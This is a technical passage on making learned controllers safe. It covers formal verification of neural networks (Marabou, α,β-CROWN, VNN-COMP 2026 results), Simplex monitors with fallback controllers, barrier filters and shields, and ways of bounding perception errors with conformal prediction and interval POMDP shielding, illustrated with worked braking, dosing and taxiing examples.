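After each dose, the concentration in their model rises to a peak and then decays. They require the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak, so what remains of earlier doses is already falling when the next one arrives. The total can then never exceed the concentration at the moment of dosing plus the new dose's own peak. This gives the contract:

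current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ critical value

The system proof is an induction on the number of doses and takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, but the peak involves exponentials, so the contract uses fractions to bound the exponentials from above and below. The Rocq proof shows that these bounds are correct. Marabou verified the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

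Even here, the property that Marabou checked is slightly weaker than the one the theorem assumes, because Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities forced the team to adapt the contract. In the generated Rocq file, the critical value is 30, and a patient within 1% of it may receive any dose below 0.001, whereas the theorem requires a dose of zero at the critical value itself. With the file's parameters, the largest possible excess is about 0.00004, which would not matter to a patient.

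The team trained this network to show that a network can meet the contract. The proof does not show that the device treats infections, because a device that gave almost no antibiotic would also pass. The proof also depends on a model that treats the body as a single container of blood.

### How a verifier searches all inputs

A verifier such as Marabou searches the permitted range for an input that violates the contract. If it proves that none exists, the contract holds. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and these make the search difficult. Once the verifier has fixed whether each neuron's input is positive, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But 300 undetermined neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰.

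Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by bounding and branching. For example, a contract might require y ≤ 1 for a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the contract. The verifier can then branch by splitting the input range at zero. On each half, one neuron outputs zero and the other at most 1, so y ≤ 1 on both halves and the contract holds.

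Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. If a neuron's input s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at most u(s − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU curve. In the example, the two neurons' outputs are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound because it treats both neurons as if they could reach their maximum at once.

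In larger networks, even linear bounds become looser with each layer, so verifiers alternate between bounding and branching. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes how a verifier can split either the input range or the state of a single neuron, and discard a branch once the bounds rule out a violation there. The linear bounds can also yield a certificate, a list of multipliers that a separate program can check with exact arithmetic. If some branches remain when time runs out, the verifier returns no verdict.

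### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best public evidence comes from an annual competition that runs verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of those problems and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on seven sets of problems.

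| Network and property | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: correct turn advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator: output near a linear model | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers: same label after rewording | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100): same label after tiny pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
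| Small vision transformers: same label after tiny pixel changes | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers: same label after pixel changes | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier: same label after pixel changes | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying control networks with a handful of inputs is now routine. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, some problems took days and others never finished. Three verifiers have now decided all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The taxiing problems are close to the running example. They join a controller to a network that generates runway images, so the verifier has to cover only the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. As in the braking proof, the result depends on how closely the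 generated images match a real camera's.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled all 18 problems for a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems changed only a single pixel. It left 77 of 200 problems undecided for transformers about two thousand times smaller, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had also removed any that a basic method could solve, so these results do not give a success rate for ordinary images.

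The property being verified matters at least as much as the network. For images, verifiers usually prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one picture do not change its label. In the transformer problems, each colour value could change by 1/255. Such a proof does not cover other pictures or show that the original label was right. No verifier could prove any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, and the winner refuted 36 of them.

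Training a network to be easier to verify usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 image classifier, trained this way, that labels 84% of test images correctly and is provably robust on 66%. When the permitted pixel changes are four times larger, the figures for the same design fall to 57% and 35%.

Language is harder still. The sentence classifiers in the table could screen questions put to a chatbot, for example by recognising when a customer asks whether they are talking to a machine. But each classifier has only 4,000 parameters and receives 30 numbers from a much larger language model, which the verifier does not analyse. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to verify the outputs of whole language models, including GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is far smaller than the model behind a modern customer-service agent. Its results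 cover only tiny changes to the internal representation of single short inputs. They also depend on a safety multiplier set by experiment, so they are not proofs in the sense used here.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, while the next-highest count was 123. The α,β-CROWN team had filtered out most problems with counterexamples when it compiled that set, so the set is unlikely to expose false proofs. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and had no incorrect results. A safety case that cites a network proof should name the tool and, where possible, include a certificate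 or a second tool's result.

### When to prove and when to guard

Engineers can realistically prove that a network meets its contract when they can write the contract in terms of the network's own inputs and outputs, the inputs are few, and the network consists mostly of simple operations such as ReLU. The crosswind controller and the dosing network both qualify. But a transparent part could also enforce either contract directly. The car's software could compute x₁ − 2x₀ and clip any command that differs from it by 1.25 or more, and the dosing device could similarly cap each dose. The system proof would then hold for any network, even an untrained one, without a neural verifier.

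This kind of guard also still works after the network is retrained, whereas every new network needs a new proof. A proof shows before deployment that the guard will never have to act. This is valuable if clipped commands make for poor driving or treatment, or if the hardware has no room for an extra check. Some contracts cannot be enforced by checking one output at a time. For example, a doctor might require that a higher drug concentration never leads to a higher dose. Finding a violation means comparing the doses for two different concentrations, and a verifier can do this for every pair of inputs. In a new set of 50 problems about this property, called monotonicity, several verifiers refuted all 50 for the collision-avoidance networks.

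The choice is easy for the retailer's agent, because nobody can verify its language model against a refund limit, but the gate can compare the amount in each tool call with the limit. The choice is harder for the taxiing aircraft's perception network. Its contract requires an estimate within a metre of the true position, and nobody can define the true position in terms of pixels for a verifier. A guard on the output can't check the estimate either, unless another sensor supplies the true position. For such a network, developers have to measure how often and how badly the estimates are wrong.

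## Guarding a learned controller with a monitor and a fallback

A guard on the crosswind car only has to compare each command with a formula. Many vehicles need a more elaborate guard, because a bad command may do no harm until seconds later. If a car accelerates towards a wall 60 metres away, for example, the danger depends on whether the brakes can still stop it in time.

The Simplex architecture reserves enough time and space for a fallback controller to take over. Its inventors proposed it in 1994 for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA (2024) describe it as an emerging way to bring machine learning and other unverified software into such systems.

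### How Simplex decides when to switch

A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor keeps the system within these states by repeating four steps in every control cycle, which may last a few milliseconds:

1. The learned controller reads the current state and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a world model to compute where that command could take the system by the end of the cycle.
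3. If the system would stay safe throughout the cycle and end it in a recoverable state, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.
4. The monitor returns control to the learned controller once the system is well inside the recoverable set, so that the two controllers don't alternate every few cycles.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) states the theorem behind this design, that a system starting in a recoverable state stays safe forever. The proof is by induction. If the monitor accepts a command, step 3 ensures that the cycle ends in a recoverable state. If the monitor rejects it, the fallback keeps the system safe by the definition of "recoverable".

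The theorem holds whatever the learned controller does, provided that the fallback is verified, the world model covers everything the real system can do, the monitor observes the true state, and the handover happens on time. For timing, Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, require separate proofs that the monitor samples the system often enough and that recovery finishes within a stated time.

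Engineers rarely know the full recoverable set, so they work with a smaller set they can verify. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start from a few initial states and compute the states the system could reach under the fallback, continuing until no new ones appear. If this set contains no unsafe state, the fallback is safe from anywhere in it. They point out that many papers on Simplex skip this step and assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule.

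### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller slows the car at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor triggers the switch. The measured distance to the obstacle is wrong by at most 3 metres. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. Since the obstacle may be 3 metres closer than measured, the monitor must trigger the switch at a measured distance of 53 metres.

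Now suppose the sensor overestimates the distance by 8 metres. The monitor still switches at a measured 53 metres, but the obstacle is only 45 metres away. After the delay, 35 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 35) = √50 ≈ 7 m/s. This is a leak, because the monitor and the fallback both worked as specified. The sensor broke its contract by supplying the wrong distance.

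In this example, if the error exceeds the permitted 3 metres by E metres, the car collides at √(10E) m/s, which is 3.2 m/s for one extra metre. The designers could allow for an 8-metre error by switching at 58 metres, but the car would then brake 5 metres earlier every time, usually unnecessarily.

The 53-metre threshold also depends on timing. If the monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the threshold has to be 55 metres. The learned controller's last command may also stay in effect during the half-second delay. If that command accelerates the car at 3 m/s², the car needs 56.6 metres to stop instead of 50. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the network could give, or cut the throttle immediately.

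### Filters that change the command

Simplex temporarily replaces the learned controller, whereas a filter such as a shield changes only the controller's unsafe commands. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that engineers can compute a shield automatically from a world model and a specification when the system has a finite number of states.

For example, a car is driving toward a wall at the end of a road divided into cells. The car is d cells from the last cell and moves v cells per step, where v is at most 3. Before each move, it can change v by one or leave it the same. To compute the shield, a program starts with all states in which the car has not crashed. It deletes each state from which every command could lead to a crash or to a deleted state, and repeats this until no such states remain.

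The first pass deletes the state with d = 0 and v = 2, because the car would move one cell and hit the wall even if it braked. The second pass deletes d = 2 and v = 3, because braking there leads to the state deleted in the first pass. At d = 4 and v = 2, the finished shield blocks acceleration but lets the learned controller either brake or keep the car's speed constant.

A system that starts in one of the remaining states always stays within them, and the shield always has at least one command to permit, because the program deleted any state without one. The theorem assumes that the model includes every possible outcome of each command and that the shield always has the correct state. Scarbro and colleagues' theorem for taxiing aircraft is a probabilistic counterpart, and its bound is also zero when the permitted risk λ is zero.

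A system with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to list, so engineers can use a barrier certificate instead. This is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −σ(h)

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but when it reaches zero it may not fall any further. If h starts at zero or above, it stays there, so the system stays safe.

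Damare and colleagues use this condition to prove that a fallback is safe. A barrier filter imposes the same condition on the learned controller's commands. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), such a filter leaves admissible commands alone and changes others as little as possible.

For the braking car, let h = d − v²/10, where d is now the distance in metres. Ignoring the delay and the sensor error, h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. It stays constant under full braking, which proves that the fallback is safe. If we choose σ(h) = h, with time in seconds, the filter permits an acceleration u only if

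u ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

The table applies this rule at 20 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 10 m/s² | None for an ordinary car |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 | The car may not accelerate |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² | The car must brake at half strength or more |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | The car must brake fully |
| 30 m | −10 | −7.5 m/s² | No available command satisfies the rule |

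With the same simplifications, Simplex would leave the network in full control until 40 metres and then brake hard. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. Its guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, the state estimate is correct, and at least one command satisfies the rule at every moment.

A guard can also enforce some deadlines. Suppose a drone must return to its charging pad within 20 minutes, and the fallback can always bring it back in 5. The learned controller can then fly for 15 minutes before the monitor switches to the fallback. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) combines such a timed switch with a filter that keeps the return possible throughout the flight.

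### Experiments with Simplex

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on two physical systems in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. They ran the neural network and the safety software in separate virtual machines on one computer, so that a crash or an attack on the network's side could not affect the safety software.

The first machine was a pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. Its monitor computed an instability index from the angles and speeds. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. In one test, the team pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability, but the fallback stabilised it. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. The slowest round trip took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond cycle.

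This monitor did not meet the conditions of the theorem because it checked the current state without predicting the next one. Time and computing resources were short, so Nesti and colleagues relied on the verified region being much smaller than the true recoverable set. They report no failures from this shortcut but recommend that designers include the prediction.

The other machine was a rover that drove down a corridor using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. As obstacles got closer, the guard limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. The guard prevented a collision when the team drove the rover toward a wall at about 3 m/s, and it triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds when they threw a cardboard box into the rover's path. These were demonstrations, so they do not provide a failure rate.

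The rover's side zones show how easily a guard can come to depend on the network. Nesti and colleagues kept the zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They argued that small zones were safe partly because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. They then doubled that output in a simulated attack. The rover still finished the course, but the argument for small zones no longer applied.

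Damare and colleagues tested a neural controller for solar panels in a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where the voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. Their monitor uses a Taylor expansion to predict the barrier function at the end of the next cycle, subtracts a bound on the prediction error, and switches to the fallback unless the result is positive. It also switches if the system might leave the range in which the bound is valid. This takes much less computation than finding all reachable states. Their 2022 proof bounds the barrier function only at the end of a cycle, so it does not rule out a brief dip below zero during the cycle, although a cycle lasts only 3.2 milliseconds.

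To see whether the monitor switched too early, the researchers used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 cycles, while the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. They also searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would make the trained network give a dangerous command, and found eight, six and five such cases in three versions of the microgrid. All of these cases caused violations when the network ran unguarded, but the guard prevented every one. The network was worth guarding because it performed better than the fallback, bringing the voltage to its target in an average of 67.5 milliseconds in the first version, compared with 102.3.

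The 2022 theorem requires an exact world model. The later paper *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* extends it to approximate models, if engineers can bound the models' error.

### Replacing the fallback's proof with runtime checks

Verifying a fallback in advance is often the hardest part of Simplex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement, so the fallback can be another neural network. In each cycle, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's next command and ends in a permanently safe situation, such as a parked car. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and executes its first command. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the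 monitor continues with the last sequence that passed.

They prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe stored sequence and the monitor accepts only permanently safe sequences. Much of what had to be proved about the fallback must now be proved about the monitor and its world model.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the runtime checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a minimum distance of 1,500.5 feet. The researchers note that proofs about the networks' individual outputs do not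 imply that aircraft will avoid each other over a whole flight.

The checks require a lot of computation. On a laptop, the flight model ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. At that speed, simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft in turn would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers make a decision every two seconds. A late result does not make the aircraft unsafe, because the stored sequence continues, but it reduces the time the learned controller spends flying the aircraft.

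### How the guard can fail

*SAFTER* (2026) points out that a monitor that checks only current clearances can switch to the fallback too late. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) measured how much warning two checks would have given in groups of 20 and 30 robots. A check on the distances between robots along their planned backup paths gave warning before only 67.0–76.9% of breaches of the safety buffer, with a median warning of 0.10–0.15 seconds. Including how fast the robots were approaching each other raised these figures to 97.8–100% and 0.85 seconds.

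How early a warning must come depends on the intervention, so *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates warnings and interventions together. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a learned monitor predicted a walking robot's falls an average of 0.58 seconds before its torso hit the ground, even under the hardest pushes. That may be enough time to soften a fall that the robot can no longer prevent.

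Sometimes no safe action is left. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres in front of the braking car, the barrier filter requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which is harder than the car can brake. Even with full braking and no delay, the car would reach the pedestrian at 10 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues warn that a barrier filter can become unsafe when its optimisation problem has no solution. Their stored sequence helps when the fallback fails to find a plan, but not if the new obstacle also blocks the stored plan. To avoid such situations, the world model has to include pedestrians who might appear, and the car has to slow down before it sees them.

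A cautious monitor sometimes calls the fallback unnecessarily. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University report that one monitor with a safety guarantee was so conservative that it frequently called the fallback for small violations. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem by enlarging the verified region during operation. When a simulated racing car was about to leave the region, their program tried to prove that the fallback would also be safe from a small area around the new state. The fallback took over 123 times in 15,000 cycles, compared with 268 times when the areas were four times as wide, because proofs about larger areas failed more often. But the smaller areas required 2,945 successful proofs instead of 803. Each proof took up to a second on a desktop computer, so a real car might have to run them in the background and use the fallback in the meantime.

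A fallback can also be wrong for the situation. Suppose the braking car's distance reading is exact, but the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s² instead of 5. The car switches 53 metres from the obstacle and still hits it at about 12 m/s, much faster than with the 8-metre sensor error. Some vehicles cannot stop at all, so Mehmood and colleagues' aircraft fly in circles instead. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several fallbacks and choose between them according to the context. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, but with this approach some part of the system must also identify the context correctly.

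A single fault can disable both the learned controller and its guard, which is called a common-cause failure. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network, the monitor and the fallback all used distances from the same LiDAR. If the LiDAR reported an obstacle as farther away than it was, separate virtual machines would not help. Nesti and colleagues recommend adding a fault detector for the sensor. When the distance comes from a neural network, developers also need to know how large the network's errors can be.

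## Measuring how perception errors weaken the guarantee

Developers can measure the taxiing network's errors only on images for which they know the aircraft's true position. They can then use these measurements in the shield that filters the aircraft's actions, or in the proof that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

Perception errors add to a risk that exists even with perfect perception. For a shield with a risk limit of λ per action, Scarbro and colleagues proved a bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ on this risk over n steps. With λ = 0.01, the bound reaches 63% after 100 steps. To reduce it to 5%, the designers would have to set λ to about 0.0005. A shield that looks further ahead may make a particular aircraft safer, but the bound does not depend on the lookahead.

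### A shield that allows for several positions

Scarbro and colleagues divide the cross-track error into five ranges and the heading error into three, which gives 15 possible states. Their conformal shield replaces the network's best guess with a set of states. The size of the set comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns one prediction into a set containing the truth with a chosen probability. In its simplest version, it has three steps:

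1. Developers run the network on, say, 99 calibration images that it did not see in training. Each image gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
2. They sort the scores. For a 95% promise they take the 95th smallest, which might be 0.9.
3. For each new image, the set contains every state to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

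If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true state.

The shield permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. If the set contains the centre of the taxiway and its left edge, the shield permits a right turn but not a left one. If the set contains both edges, no turn is safe in both states, and going straight may not be safe either. When the shield permits no action, the aircraft needs some other response, such as stopping or alerting a person.

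Scarbro and colleagues trained and calibrated their network on images from a simulated robot, then used a model checker to calculate how often the aircraft would fail or get stuck. Raising the guaranteed coverage from 95% to 99.5% made failures rarer, but it also made the prediction sets larger, so the aircraft got stuck more often. The aircraft completed more runs at 95% than with a shield that used only the network's best guess, but it completed fewer at the higher levels.

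### How a controller can invalidate the promise

The 95% is an average over the calibration images, and the rate can differ widely between positions. Suppose 90% of those images show the aircraft near the centreline, where the set contains the true state 99% of the time. The other 10% show it near the edge, where the set contains the true state only 59% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 95%. If a new controller puts the aircraft near the edge half the time, the average falls to 79%, even though the network and the weather have not changed.

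The shield causes this kind of change, because blocking some actions alters where the aircraft goes. Calibration data from an unshielded aircraft therefore do not establish the promise for a shielded one. Scarbro and colleagues suggest calibrating the network, running the shielded aircraft in simulation, recalibrating on the images from those runs, and repeating. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee they want. Even that guarantee would be modest, since it would mean only that the chosen action is probably safe if the aircraft perceives its position perfectly from then on.

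### Tracking every belief the data allow

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring errors separately for each true state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the controller never sees the true state directly.) The paper estimates confusion rates, such as how often the network reports "left of centre" when the aircraft is at the centre. If a controller visits the edge more often, the confusion rate there does not change.

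Each rate is estimated from a limited number of images, so it gets a confidence interval. If the network never makes a certain mistake in 100 images, the 95% interval for that mistake's rate runs from 0 to 3.6%. With 16 states and 16 possible outputs, there are 256 rates, and the safety argument depends on all of the intervals containing the true rates at once. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the intervals raises the upper end of this one to 8.8%.

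During operation, the shield tracks beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every state. After each image, the shield updates a belief by moving the probabilities according to the aircraft's dynamics, multiplying each one by the chance of the network's latest output in that state, and then rescaling them to add up to 1. Because the confusion rates are intervals, many beliefs are consistent with the same history. The exact set of these beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield keeps a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. These limits include every consistent belief and some inconsistent ones.

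Scarbro and Mangal illustrate one update with two states. The vehicle stays where it is, and the current belief gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then produces an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest when the old one was lowest and the output was the weakest possible evidence for state 1:

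(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54

It is highest at the opposite extremes:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.87

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1. The shield permits the action if its probability of being safe is at least a threshold β under every belief within the limits. It permits the action when β = 0.5 and blocks it when β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would calculate a single probability of 0.73 and permit the action in both cases.

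### What the interval shield guarantees

Let γ be the lowest probability that the aircraft stays safe for one more step after an action that would be permissible if its position were known. Scarbro and Mangal prove that the aircraft stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

(βγ)ᴴ

This holds if the aircraft starts in a safe state and the true confusion rates lie within their intervals. When developers construct the intervals, they choose the confidence level for the second condition.

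The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. In the experiments γ is 1, so over 20 steps β = 0.95 guarantees a safety probability of only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and β = 0.90 guarantees 0.12. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would need β ≈ 0.9974. The shield would then block any action with more than a 0.3% chance of being unsafe. With a camera that often leaves several positions plausible, it could block almost every action.

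The bound is also very conservative. With β = 0.95, the simulated taxiing aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs, well above the guaranteed 36%. With β = 0.90, it avoided failure in 74.5% of runs, while the guarantee was 12%. Runs in which the aircraft got stuck count as safe here, as they do in the theorem.

The model may not be cautious enough about repeated errors. It allows the confusion rates to vary within their intervals from one image to the next, but otherwise treats errors on successive images as independent once the position is known. If the network misreads 10% of images at some position, the model assigns a probability of 0.1% to three misreadings in a row there. If one patch of glare causes all three, the true probability could be close to 10%.

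### Failing or getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shields on several simulated systems. TaxiNet is a version of the taxiing aircraft, with confusion rates from real taxiing data. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with 50 states but has only three possible observations. The table compares the interval shield with a point-estimate shield, which tracks one belief calculated from the best estimate of each confusion rate. Each row summarises 200 runs, of 20 steps for TaxiNet and 25 for Obstacle.

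| System | Shield | β | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Interval | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | Point estimate | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Point estimate | 0.90 | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| Obstacle | Interval | 0.95 | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Obstacle | Point estimate | 0.95 | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |

On TaxiNet, the point-estimate shield failed in 35.5% of runs and the interval shield in 25.5%, each using the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. The 95% intervals for these rates, 29–43% and 20–32%, overlap slightly, and picking the best of nine thresholds makes both shields look somewhat better than they are. When the researchers searched within the measured intervals for the confusion rates that would cause the most failures, the interval shield still did better, failing in 27% of runs compared with 37.5% for the point-estimate shield.

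The third row makes the choice less obvious, because the point-estimate shield with β = 0.90 completed more runs than the interval shield. It failed about as often as before but almost never got stuck. Switching from this setting to the interval shield would prevent about 10 failures per 100 runs but leave about 20 more aircraft stuck. That is worthwhile if a stuck run is less than about half as bad as a failure. This probably holds for an aircraft that can wait on the taxiway for a tug, but it does not hold for a vehicle that cannot stop safely.

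On Obstacle, the interval shield failed in only about 6% of runs, but it got stuck in about 80%. The robot cannot determine its position well enough from three observations, and a shield cannot supply the missing information. TaxiNet has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its aircraft leaves the safe range in a quarter of 20-step runs, and a better camera or network would help more than a better shield.

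Scarbro and Mangal also compared their method with the conformal shield, using the simulated taxiing images described earlier. With a 99.5% guarantee, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. With a 95% guarantee, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The interval shield's lowest failure rate was 32%, with 46% of runs getting stuck. The conformal shield discards useful information because it ignores previous images and treats every state in the set alike, however improbable.

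The extra information takes time to process. On TaxiNet, the interval shield took an average of 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the point-estimate shield, and it was too slow to run on a system with 344 states. The extra information may also be unnecessary when each observation nearly identifies the state. In a pole-balancing task where this was true, every shield that the researchers could run failed in at most 3% of runs at its best setting and never got stuck.

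### How much error a controller can tolerate

Developers can also start from the controller and ask how wrong an estimate can be before it endangers the aircraft. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls the answer a perception contract. The contract describes the estimation errors that still preserve an invariant, a condition such as "the aircraft is on the taxiway" that must remain true after every step.

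For example, suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and its controller estimates the aircraft's position and steers it one metre per step towards the centreline. While the aircraft is within 9 metres of the centreline, one step can't take it past the limit, so the contract permits any error. Beyond 9 metres, the estimate must place the aircraft on the correct side of the centreline. If the aircraft is 9.5 metres to the right, the controller still steers left when the estimate is 9 metres too far left, but it steers right, past the limit, when the estimate is 10 metres too far left.

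Average accuracy can therefore be misleading. A network usually off by 3 metres could meet this contract, while one usually off by half a metre could violate it through rare large errors near the edge. The 2023 paper presents algorithms that learn such contracts from a finite set of images. They worked well on test images for two systems, a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows.

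Perception errors also vary with the state, for instance because images blur at high speed. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) use this variation to obtain tighter proofs in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They divide the possible states into regions and record the largest error in each region during each calibration run. They apply conformal prediction to these maxima to get an error bound for each region. A verification tool then computes all the states the vehicle could reach if the perception errors stay within the bounds.

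The guarantee covers a whole run because developers calibrate on whole runs. It holds even if errors on successive images depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A 95% guarantee over 90 steps therefore stays at 95% instead of shrinking with each step to 0.95⁹⁰. But each additional region requires more data. A single bound for the whole system needs at least 19 calibration runs for 95% confidence. With seven regions, each region's bound may fail in only 5%/7 of runs, so developers need at least 139 runs that pass through each region.

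Waite and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to build up momentum in a valley to climb a hill. On a track 1.8 units long, a single error bound produced a set of reachable positions up to 0.939 units wide, more than half the track. Using a separate bound for each of seven position regions reduced the maximum width to 0.115. Bounds that varied with time instead of position gave a maximum of 0.225 but took a fifth as long to verify.

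The advantage over time-based bounds can be smaller. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a model of a small racing car that senses the walls with LiDAR. They verified with 95% confidence that the car stays at least 21.1 cm from the walls, compared with 20.0 cm using the best time-based bounds. Both methods took around 200 hours. On the first car, the time-based maximum fell to 0.177 when Geng and colleagues used more runs to tune the bounds.

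### When conditions change after deployment

All these measurements describe the conditions in which developers made them. Distribution shift means that the data in operation differ from the data used for the measurements. A new controller causes one kind of shift by changing which states the aircraft visits. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish this from deployment shift, which changes the error rates within each state. Fog, a scratched lens or worn paint on the centreline can cause deployment shift. Retraining the network also changes the error rates.

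| Evidence | After a change of controller | After fog, a new camera or retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets for single images | Calibrate again | Calibrate again |
| Confusion rates for each state | Still valid if the states are narrow enough | Measure again |
| Largest error per region in whole runs | Collect new runs | Collect new runs |
| Perception contract | Derive a new contract | Check the network against the contract again |

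The qualification about narrow states matters because each state covers a range of positions. If images are harder to read at one end of the range, a controller that keeps the aircraft there will raise the confusion rate.

Scarbro and Mangal suggest that their intervals give some protection against deployment shift, since the true rates may lie anywhere within them. But the width of an interval depends on the number of images, not on how much the weather may change. If an error never occurs in 100 images, the upper limit on its rate is 3.6%. If it never occurs in 10,000 images, the limit is about 0.04%. A larger dataset collected in clear weather therefore gives a better estimate of the clear-weather rate, but its narrower interval leaves less room for the rate to be different in fog.

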